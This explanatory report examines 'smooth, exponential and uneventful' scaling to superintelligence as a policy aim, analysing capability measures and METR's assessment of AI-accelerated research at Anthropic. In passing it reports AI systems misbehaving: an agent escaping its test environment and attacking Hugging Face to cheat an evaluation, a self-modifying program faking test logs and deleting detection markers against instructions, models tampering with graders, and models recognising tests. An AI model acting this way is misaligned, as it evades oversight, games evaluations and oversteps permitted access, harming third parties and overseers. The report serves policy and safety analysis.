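# Smooth, Exponential and Uneventful Scaling to Superintelligence as a Policy Aim

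## What the aim says and who has stated it

Some of the people who build or govern artificial intelligence (AI) aim for smooth, exponential and uneventful scaling to superintelligence. They want AI systems to keep improving at a steady proportional rate, without sudden leaps or serious accidents, until the systems surpass human beings and beyond that point. The wording comes from *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The essay ends, "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." The trade publication AI News wrote that the line sounded "less like a prediction and more like a prayer". Anyone who wants to make the aim a policy must first decide what it would rule out.

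### Scaling, and AI that works on AI

Scaling means making AI more capable by training bigger models on more data with more computing power, or compute. Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, and their performance improves fairly regularly as these inputs grow. Researchers call these relationships scaling laws. In a 2024 essay, Altman wrote that they hold "to a shocking degree of precision", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *AI will be more intelligent than humans 'in a few thousand days'*. In *The Intelligence Age*, his notes on the essay, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood concluded that frontier models will keep needing bigger, faster and more expensive machines. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it.

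OpenAI uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Turning compute and data into better models takes people who can invent training methods, write code and run experiments, and the supply of these people limits how fast a company can go. AI that does part of the work loosens this limit. A better model speeds up the research that produces the next model, which then does a larger share of the work in the following round. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human work. If this loop kept accelerating progress, the result would be an intelligence explosion.

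Suppose some measure of capability C doubles every T months, so that after t months C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T). Growth is exponential as long as T stays constant. If T is twelve months, capability quadruples in two years. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (twelve months, then six, then three), the infinite series adds up to 24 months, so in theory capability becomes infinite after two years. No real process could follow this pattern to its end, because chips and electricity would run short, but one could follow it for a while. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, calls this pattern superexponential or hyperbolic growth and gives recursive self-improvement as one possible cause.

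Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. In November he said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might be able to in the near future, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

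### Three claims in one sentence

"Smoothly" means without jumps. A jump is an advance well above trend, and one can measure it by how many months or years of earlier progress it equals. Continuity is the degree to which each advance follows from the trend before it. CeSIA suggests thinking of continuity as a measure of surprise, and gives nuclear weapons as a historical jump in explosive power and computer processors as an example of more continuous improvement. Jumps can come from a new training method or from an overhang, which is a stock of unused chips, algorithms or data that somebody suddenly puts to use.

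"Exponentially" means that the doubling time stays constant. In everyday speech the word often means only "very fast", which would also describe the hyperbolic curve above and almost any other steep curve.

"Uneventfully" means without serious events, where an event is an accident, an unauthorised act or a misuse involving an AI system, with effects outside the developer's own tests. An example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment, got onto the internet and attacked the platform in an attempt to cheat on an internal evaluation. Mass unemployment would not count as an event, so Altman's gentle path could still be uneventful in this sense, even though he expects "whole classes of jobs going away".

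The speed of AI progress is separate from its continuity. Very rapid progress can match what forecasters predicted, and slow progress can come in sudden jumps. People often confuse the two, partly because of the older terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff (takeoff is the period when AI becomes dramatically more powerful). CeSIA reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, compares even a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster.

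None of the three claims follows from the others, as examples of a few invented companies show. The measure used in these examples is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the work.

The first company's time horizon doubles in twelve months, then in nine, then in seven. Outside forecasters had fitted that accelerating curve beforehand, every release matches it, and nothing goes wrong. Progress is smooth and uneventful, but it is not exponential because the doubling time keeps shrinking.

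At the second company, the horizon doubles every six months. It is two hours in January, so the trend predicts four hours in July, but the July model reaches 64. That is four doublings above trend, which puts the model two years ahead of schedule. The company keeps the model under guard and harms nobody, and the horizon then goes back to doubling every six months. A very large jump has occurred without an event or a lasting change in the growth rate.

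A third company's horizon doubles predictably every six months for five years. In the fourth year, one of its agents disables a hospital network's scheduling system while working for a customer, and patients miss their operations. The company's growth is smooth and exponential but not uneventful.

If the first two companies had also had the third one's accident, the first would be left with only smoothness and the second with only a steady growth rate. A company could also have both a jump and a shrinking doubling time but avoid accidents by luck. So a good record on one count is no evidence that the other two hold.

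Altman's sentence also contains no number, so a doubling time of three months would fit it, as would one of three years. Counting 2,000 working hours to the year, a model that handles one-hour tasks needs about 18 doublings to reach tasks that would take a person a century. That would take under five years at the shorter doubling time and a little over fifty at the longer one, and the two would be very different to live through. The word "through" raises a further difficulty because it extends the aim past the point where human working time is a natural unit. OpenAI acknowledged in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that it does not know how to think about systems that could do centuries of a person's work.

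### The published statements, 2023 to 2025

Much of the thinking behind the aim predates the essay. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said a gradual transition to a world with AGI was better than a sudden one because it would give people and institutions time to see what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes were still fairly low. The company also wanted to release weaker systems first, to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right".

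OpenAI's forecast in the same document did not quite match this preference. The company thought progress would likely continue beyond the first AGI, possibly at the pace of the past decade for a long time. But it also thought that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress might bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably move fast in its final stages. On that forecast, progress would depart from the exponential when the stakes are highest.

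OpenAI believed a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and expected that AGI developers would need to coordinate to "slow down at critical junctures". It said the most advanced projects might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used to create new models. It also asked for independent audits before release and for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run. These proposals are vague about dates and thresholds, but they are closer to a policy than the sentence that later gave the aim its name. In a companion piece, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI also called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, with people around the world deciding democratically on the bounds. It admitted that it did not yet know how to design such a mechanism.

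OpenAI made its fullest argument for continuity in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once pictured AGI as a single moment when toy systems would turn into world-changing ones, but had come to see the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". If AGI arrives in one leap, developers can only practice for it, by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they need, as OpenAI did when it at first declined to release GPT-2, an early language model. If AGI arrives gradually, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI therefore recommends iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models in modest steps so that developers and society can learn from each.

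The argument holds only if progress is continuous. OpenAI supports this by observing that models have grown steadily more useful over the years and that this has been an advantage for safety, but past progress does not prove that future progress will be continuous. The company warned that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Even if usefulness rises steadily, the causes of failure may not change as steadily.

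Altman's essay, from the same year, says exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". Exponentials do look like this from any point. If capability doubles every year, the level five years ahead is 32 times today's, the level five years ago was one thirty-second of today's, and the same ratios hold at any other date. But a hyperbolic curve is also smooth and looks even steeper ahead, so Altman's description supports "smoothly" without supporting "exponentially".

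Other passages in the essay suggest that the doubling time would shrink rather than stay constant. Altman calls the help that existing tools give to AI researchers "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also describes other loops, in which AI earns money that pays for more data centres and robots may one day build more robots and factories. If researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, he says, the rate of progress would be "quite different". Taken literally, doing ten years' research in one year would cut a doubling time of twelve months to little more than one month. He is also franker about accidents than his last line suggests, and expects that "some things will go really wrong" and that society will learn from them. Altman therefore predicts that scaling will be smooth, but only hopes that it will be exponential and uneventful.

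Altman recommends two steps, in order, though he introduces them with a "might". The first is for developers to solve the alignment problem, by which he means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Neither step concerns the growth rate. Altman does not say what should happen if capability keeps doubling on schedule and alignment runs late.

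In the same month, Fortune (2025) discussed the essay alongside an experiment that gave some reason to expect that conflict. The experiment used the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code. The program had faked test logs. When the researchers tried to train it to stop, the faking declined in many cases, but in others the program removed the markers they were using to detect it, against explicit instructions. They noticed because they could read every change to the code. This was one small experiment, and it harmed nobody outside the laboratory, so it did not count as an event. But it shows that a self-improving system can tamper with the checks on its own improvement.

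In November 2025 OpenAI made firmer forecasts. It expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones from 2028 on. It estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling fortyfold a year, or by half about every ten weeks. Even so, it predicted that daily life would feel "surprisingly constant", because the way people live has a lot of inertia. That last forecast is about how the change would feel, so accidents could still happen even if it proved right.

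OpenAI's five recommendations were shared safety standards among the leading developers, public oversight in proportion to capability, an "AI resilience ecosystem" modeled on the cybersecurity industry, regular measurement of AI's effects, and wide access for individuals. OpenAI did not recommend a rate of progress, but said safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down near recursive self-improvement. It also said nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly.

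### Neighbouring aims, and the turn of 2026

The aim is easy to confuse with four other positions. Advocates of a halt want capabilities to stop advancing. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily halting them. It is a tool that could serve the aim by holding steady a doubling time that would otherwise shrink. The technology writer Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, makes that connection in a slogan, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Advocates of racing want to stay ahead of rivals. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports President Trump's reply to calls for a slowdown,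 "whoever wins AI wins", which gives no reason to avoid a jump so long as one's own side makes it. Those who regard AI as an ordinary technology expect it to spread as the printing press and the internet did, slowly enough for conventional policy to cope, so they see little need to manage how fast capabilities advance.

In 2026 Altman moved towards pacing. He had criticised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, saying it missed most of the technical nuance. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, he conceded on a podcast that progress might have to slow so that society could prepare, Inc. Russia reported. By September he was saying that pacing meant accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible, but not stopping, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. This was partly a return to OpenAI's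 2023 position, which had talked of slowing at critical junctures. Amodei made a similar move. He thought slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but by September 2026 he considered it necessary. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, Alberto writes.

Altman went further in a post on 30 November 2026, writing that society needs "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". He said those limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow, and called this "not a natural position for me". Such limits are hard to reconcile with "exponentially", because capability would then grow only as fast as safety evidence and human ability permitted, and nobody could fix the doubling time in advance. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence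 Control Question* (2026) prints the post in full and reports that OpenAI added the same day that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

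## Turning the aim into tests that can be failed

A government that adopted Altman's sentence as policy would need a way to tell whether it had failed. It would have to pick a measure of capability and fit a trend to past values. Before the next model arrives, it would also have to announce how far above the trend a model must be to count as a jump, and how bad an accident must be to count as an event.

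Without that announcement, people can set the limit after seeing the result. Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in late 2026 illustrate the problem. Teams of specialists worked with the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the next threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi accepted that judgment but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

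### Counting a jump in months

Suppose capability doubles every T months, and a new model has R times the capability of a predecessor that came out t months earlier. The number of doublings in R is log₂R, so the new model represents T × log₂R months of progress. Subtracting the months that actually passed gives the size of the jump:

J = T × log₂R − t

Suppose time horizons are expected to double every four months, and a new model comes out two months after the old one. On trend, the new model's time horizon should be 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, times as long. If the old model managed ten-hour tasks, the new one should manage tasks of about 14 hours. If it manages 40-hour tasks instead, the time horizon has doubled twice, which is eight months of progress in two months, so the model is six months ahead of schedule.

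The size of the jump depends heavily on T. With a doubling time of seven months, the same fourfold gain packs 14 months of progress into two, and the jump doubles to 12 months. With a doubling time of three months, the jump shrinks to four months. Two honest analysts who start from different trends can therefore disagree by a factor of three about the jump between the same two models.

It is also safer to measure from the trend line than from the previous model. If the previous model was four months below trend, a new model that makes six months more progress than expected ends up only two months above trend. Release dates are also unreliable, because a company can hold back a finished model for half a year. The strongest internal models do not appear in public data.

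### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the scores no longer show further progress. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Easy tests allow weak models to be compared with middling ones, and harder tests allow middling models to be compared with strong ones. Epoch uses more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores per model. It anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

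The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. An older edition of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, from December 2025, estimated 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 13 to 18, so the two estimates are compatible. At 14 points a year, a one-point gain takes a little under a month.

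Epoch also publishes a trend value for each week up to January 2027, and the range in which the next record model should fall nine times out of ten. The range is close to a ready-made test for jumps. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The trend value for that date is 168.2, and the top of the range is about 174.3. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* puts the model level with Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2. Fable scored 173.4, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. That score is about 5 points, or four and a half months, above trend. It is within Epoch's range and so not a jump, though it would have been one on 22 October.

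Progress may also be accelerating. The record in June was 162.5, so the frontier gained nearly 11 points in just over five months, which would take a little over nine months at the usual rate. But scores for recent models are uncertain by about three points either way, and this is one stretch of a noisy series. If the next few records are also far above the trend line, the trend has steepened, and the claim that scaling proceeds "exponentially" will be in doubt.

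Refitting a trend can also hide a jump. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. That was about sixteen months ahead of Epoch's line for non-reasoning models and well outside the 90% range. It was less than two months ahead of Epoch's newer line, which starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch had reasons to start a new line, and it drew both lines later, so a forecaster in 2024 would have had somewhat different numbers. But a government that refits its trend after every surprise will never record a jump, so it has to score each model against the line it published before the model came out.

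### How the scale decides what looks smooth

A time horizon that runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 hours looks flat and then alarmingly steep on an ordinary graph, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, where each doubling takes up the same height. Epoch AI took the logarithm of time horizons for this reason when it tested several measures for changes of trend.

Choosing the right axis can make almost any curve straight. A hyperbolic curve, whose doubling time keeps shrinking, has the form C = k/(t* − t), where t* is the date at which C would become infinite. Plotting 1/C instead of C gives a straight line that falls to zero at t*.

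The scale therefore needs a meaning outside the graph, as hours of human work have, at least while humans can still do the tasks. Index points lack one, so a steady gain of 14 points a year could reflect either a constant or a changing doubling time in some real ability. The ECI is good for spotting departures from the recent trend, but it is weaker evidence that growth is exponential.

### METR's time horizons

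METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The procedure, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets it out, begins with people who do the tasks while someone times them. METR then runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

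p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is how long the task takes a person and b is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If b is 1 and h is 16 hours, the model reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of four hours or less.

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the possible faster doubling time as four months. METR (2026) then switched to a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, leaving out some that were no longer available or had been far from the frontier. The new values mostly fell within the old margins of error, but the doubling time since 2024 came out at 89 days. All three figures come from METR,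 and much of the difference between them is due to the choice of starting year.

The tasks range from one second to 16 hours, which limits the horizons they can measure. Placing the curve's 50% point requires tasks that the model usually fails, so once a model passes more than half of the longest ones, its horizon lies somewhere beyond the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats values above 16 hours as unreliable, and METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, which it assessed in spring 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The tasks can't currently distinguish a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 100 hours, although at a four-month doubling time the two are more than nine months of progress apart. Longer tasks would help, but adding them is slow because timing a person on a month-long task takes a month.

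Cheating makes the figures even less certain. Suppose a model passes 12 of 20 ten-hour tasks, four of them by tampering with the program that marks its work. If the examiners accept those four passes, the success rate is 60% and the horizon is longer than ten hours. If they count them as failures, the rate is 40% and the horizon is shorter. If they discard them, the model has passed 8 out of 16, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly ten hours. Changing the rule between two models could create a jump or hide one, so anyone publishing a trend should state the rule and preferably give the result under each alternative.

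METR's tasks are also all software or research work, so they would not detect a large gain in robotics. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored 41% on a robotics benchmark called Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%.

### ARC-AGI-3, and a jump that depends on the measure

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the AI gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The best scores rose from almost zero to nearly 80% within eight months of the benchmark's launch in March 2026. The first reports of the intermediate records are ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

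| Model and date (2026) | Score | Gain in percentage points | Multiple of the score above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March | 0.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, late May | 1.5% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July | 7.8% | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 30.2% | 22.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 62.7% | 32.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% | 16.3 | 1.3 |

GPT-6 Astra made the largest gain in percentage points, but GPT-5.6 Sol's was the largest as a multiple of the previous score. Neither measure suits a score that cannot exceed 100%, and statisticians often prefer odds, the ratio of successes to failures. If the score starts at 0.5% and the odds quadruple at each step, the scores are 0.5%, 2%, 7%, 24%, 56% and 84%, fairly close to the real series. Steady growth in the odds can therefore look like a sudden leap in the middle of the percentage scale.

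This reassuring reading doesn't fit the release dates. Sol came out six weeks after Opus 4.8, and its odds were between five and six times as high. Opus 5 came out 15 days after Sol, with odds five times as high again. That looks like a jump on any of these scales.

Yet Opus 5 scored 161.6 on the ECI, about two points below trend and below the June record. Both results can be right. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the other benchmark, attributed the large gain there to stronger logical reasoning in unfamiliar settings, whereas the ECI combines many skills, most of which had not changed much. Broad indices are better for detecting a general jump, but averaging can hide a large gain in one ability, including a dangerous one.

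A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

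OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* used the higher figure to claim that the model "saturates" the benchmark. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web, had compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The article adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. Better software around a model is real progress that benefits users, but a trend has to be measured with the same harness throughout, or somebody will mistake a change of harness for a jump in the model's ability.

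This measure is also nearing its ceiling. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter in November, against 70.3% on the Standard harness. ARC Prize found that the original Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so we can learn little more from the games about how far a model surpasses people.

### Forecasts of a plateau

Every real-world exponential trend eventually ends, usually by bending into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. People often infer from this that the bend will come soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects cases where that inference failed. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power would. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's time horizons and forecast a flattening,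 but the next model released departed from their curve.

This mistake is easy to make because an S-curve far below its ceiling is almost identical to an exponential. A standard S-curve is C = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling. Even when C has reached a tenth of K, the two curves differ by only about 11%, far less than the uncertainty in a typical time horizon estimate. Early data therefore contain almost no information about where the ceiling is, and the ceiling of an S-curve fitted to them will tend to reflect noise in the last few points.

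Extending the old line has not worked well either. In the original METR paper, OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, the frontier would have reached 16 hours around February 2027. It got there in roughly May 2026, as a four-month doubling time would have predicted. Extending Epoch's non-reasoning line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, whereas the actual score was 162. Those extrapolations were all too low, but extrapolations can also be too high. The airspeed record climbed through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation.

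Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's Law for trends that nobody understands. This is the rule of thumb that things last about as long again as they have lasted so far. If a trend has run for n years, its chance of surviving another s years is n/(n + s). Dating the present era of AI from 2019 gives seven years, and so a 22% chance that the trend ends within two more. But according to the same post, the clock should start when the trend last changed shape, which was September 2024 on Epoch's data. That makes the chance of another change within two years nearly half. The rule also doesn't predict whether the change would be a slowdown or a further acceleration. A published trend is useful for judging how surprising a new result is, but it is a poor basis for promising dates.

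### A scorecard

The scorecard below is this report's own proposal, thresholds included. A public body that does not build AI models could issue it every quarter.

| Claim | What to measure | Fails if | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Months by which the best new model exceeds an ECI trend published before its release | More than 6 | About 4.5, a pass |
| Exponential | ECI points gained by the frontier in twelve months, against a published rate of 14 | Below 9 or above 19 for two quarters running | About 20, a first warning |
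| Uneventful | Events above the severity threshold in twelve months | One or more | At least one, a fail |
| Still measurable | Broad or widely used public measures with room left at the top | Fewer than two | ECI and ARC-AGI-3 (Standard harness), a narrow pass |

The six-month limit is slightly above the top of Epoch's range, which lies about five months above trend. Even with perfectly steady progress, one record model in twenty would land above that range by luck, so the extra room avoids some false alarms. Measured against the older trend, o1 would have failed this test easily.

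The limits for the growth rate are about a third above and below 14 points, because a smaller deviation might be measurement error. Each score has an error of some three points, so the difference between two scores is uncertain by about four. The test uses the ECI because METR doesn't have tasks long enough to measure current models' doubling time in hours of work, which would be a better measure.

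The severity threshold is harder to set because no formula supplies it. If it is too low, every wrong answer from a chatbot counts and the aim fails constantly. If only mass deaths count, an AI agent could break into another company's computers without registering as a failure. A workable rule would count a death or serious injury, a loss above $10 million, a day's failure of an essential service, or any access by an AI system to outside computers without their owner's permission. Unauthorised access should count even if it does no damage, because it means the developer has lost control of where its system acts. The July break-in at Hugging Face qualifies as unauthorised access. For the other kinds of harm, investigators should ask whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI. Near misses should be listed separately and carry no penalty, or companies will have a reason to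 hide them.

The table leaves out the danger thresholds that developers set for themselves, which can catch things that a general index misses. For instance, thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But companies judge whether their own models meet these thresholds, and thezvi calls Anthropic's borderline decisions "a function of vibes". OpenAI also found more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra that the model could tell when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which would make the public measures less reliable too. A government could print the developers' declarations beneath the table, with the evidence for each, and keep some test tasks secret so that companies cannot train for them.

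## Measuring how far AI already speeds up its own development

Public scores cover only the models that outsiders can test. Months before outsiders see its newest model, a company is already using it to help build the next one. If this speeds up research, the doubling time will shrink, and the evidence will appear first in the companies' internal records. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to examine some of its records.

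### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team examined whether AI was accelerating research and development (R&D) at Anthropic, and on 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, counts of code written, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys, but held back a few items as too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic for their scores.

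METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Most but not all of the team held this view. METR had reasons to expect a smaller speedup. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and progress depends heavily on compute, so a marked acceleration would need an unusual increase in something else.

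### How METR fitted the trend

The public part of the case rests on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR plotted each model's score against a date. For a model that Anthropic never released, the date was the day most employees could start using it. The graph includes three recent unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

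The question is whether the line through these points gets steeper in October 2025. If t is the time since that month in years, one can write the score as

S(t) = S₀ + b × t before October 2025
S(t) = S₀ + k × b × t afterwards

where b is the old rate in points a year and k is the speed-up. METR's estimate of k is 1.9. The later slope is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15.

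That difference matters for what counts as scaling "exponentially". Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon went with a gain of about five points on the Epoch index. If AECI points are worth roughly the same, 15 points a year means a doubling every four months and 29 points means one every two months, so a company that had promised a constant doubling time would have broken its promise.

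The figure of 1.9 is one of several, and two of the others come from outsiders. One is from the philosopher Toby Ord, and Rodriguez calls it the strongest pushback she has seen (*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). The other is from a reader of the report, who redrew METR's graph several ways and posted the results in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026).

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
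| Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, varying the analysis of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for a one-off jump at Claude Mythos | 1.4 |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope after it | 1.63 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is wider because it reflects a more basic assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is spread along the scale. The farther apart the hardest tasks are on the scale, the more points a model gains by solving a few more of them. Brinsa writes that METR found most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The scores alone therefore can't establish that the pace of progress has doubled, though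 progress speeds up at least a little in every version.

METR acknowledges two possible reasons why the figure is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or it may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than they did.

### A steeper slope or a single jump

Ord's objection starts from the graph of public models alone, which shows a step up at Claude Mythos and much the same slope on either side of it. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs tend to bring a one-off gain. If the index normally rises 15 points a year and one large model adds another eight, the year's total of 23 points looks like a speed-up of about 1.5 times, even though the underlying rate hasn't changed.

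If there was only a single jump, later models should show progress returning to 15 points a year from a higher starting point. Models 2, 3 and 4 came after Mythos, and they made a lasting change of slope look more likely. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that adding the newer unreleased models also raised the estimate from Anthropic's published 1.7 to METR's 1.9. But three models are not many, and dprkay suspects that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 are variants of models already on the graph, because they share dates with public models and their scores differ from those models' by less than two points. If so, they add less independent evidence than they seem to.

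*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of short posts, offered a different explanation after METR's report. It attributes the steeper industry trend that came with reasoning models in 2024 to faster progress at OpenAI. Anthropic's trend did not steepen then, but its slope doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that this could be the effect of the same change in training method, a year later. Each company would then have sped up once, and neither speed-up would need to be explained by AI doing research.

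The idea fits the lower figure that METR gets when it includes other developers, and METR lists an unusually slow early period at Anthropic as a reason its estimate may be too high. A new training method should raise the slope only once, whereas if AI assistance is the main cause, the slope should keep rising as the assistants improve, and OpenAI's line should bend a second time. METR saw some signs that certain growth rates had risen further in recent months, but the public can't inspect them.

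### What is behind the speed-up

METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and says it is confident that compute did not cause the steeper slope, though it would be the simplest explanation. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but it did so before October 2025 too, so the old slope already includes the benefit. Compute could explain the steeper slope only if it had begun to grow faster.

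However, money also buys inputs that don't show up in the size of training runs, such as extra staff and compute for small experiments. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which does not mean that AI does 80% of the research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the acceleration is the extra 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72. By this estimate, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

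The speed-up began at about the point when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is some evidence that AI contributed to it. The interviews suggest how AI may have done so. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Nearly all of this is AI assisting human researchers, though METR heard of early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

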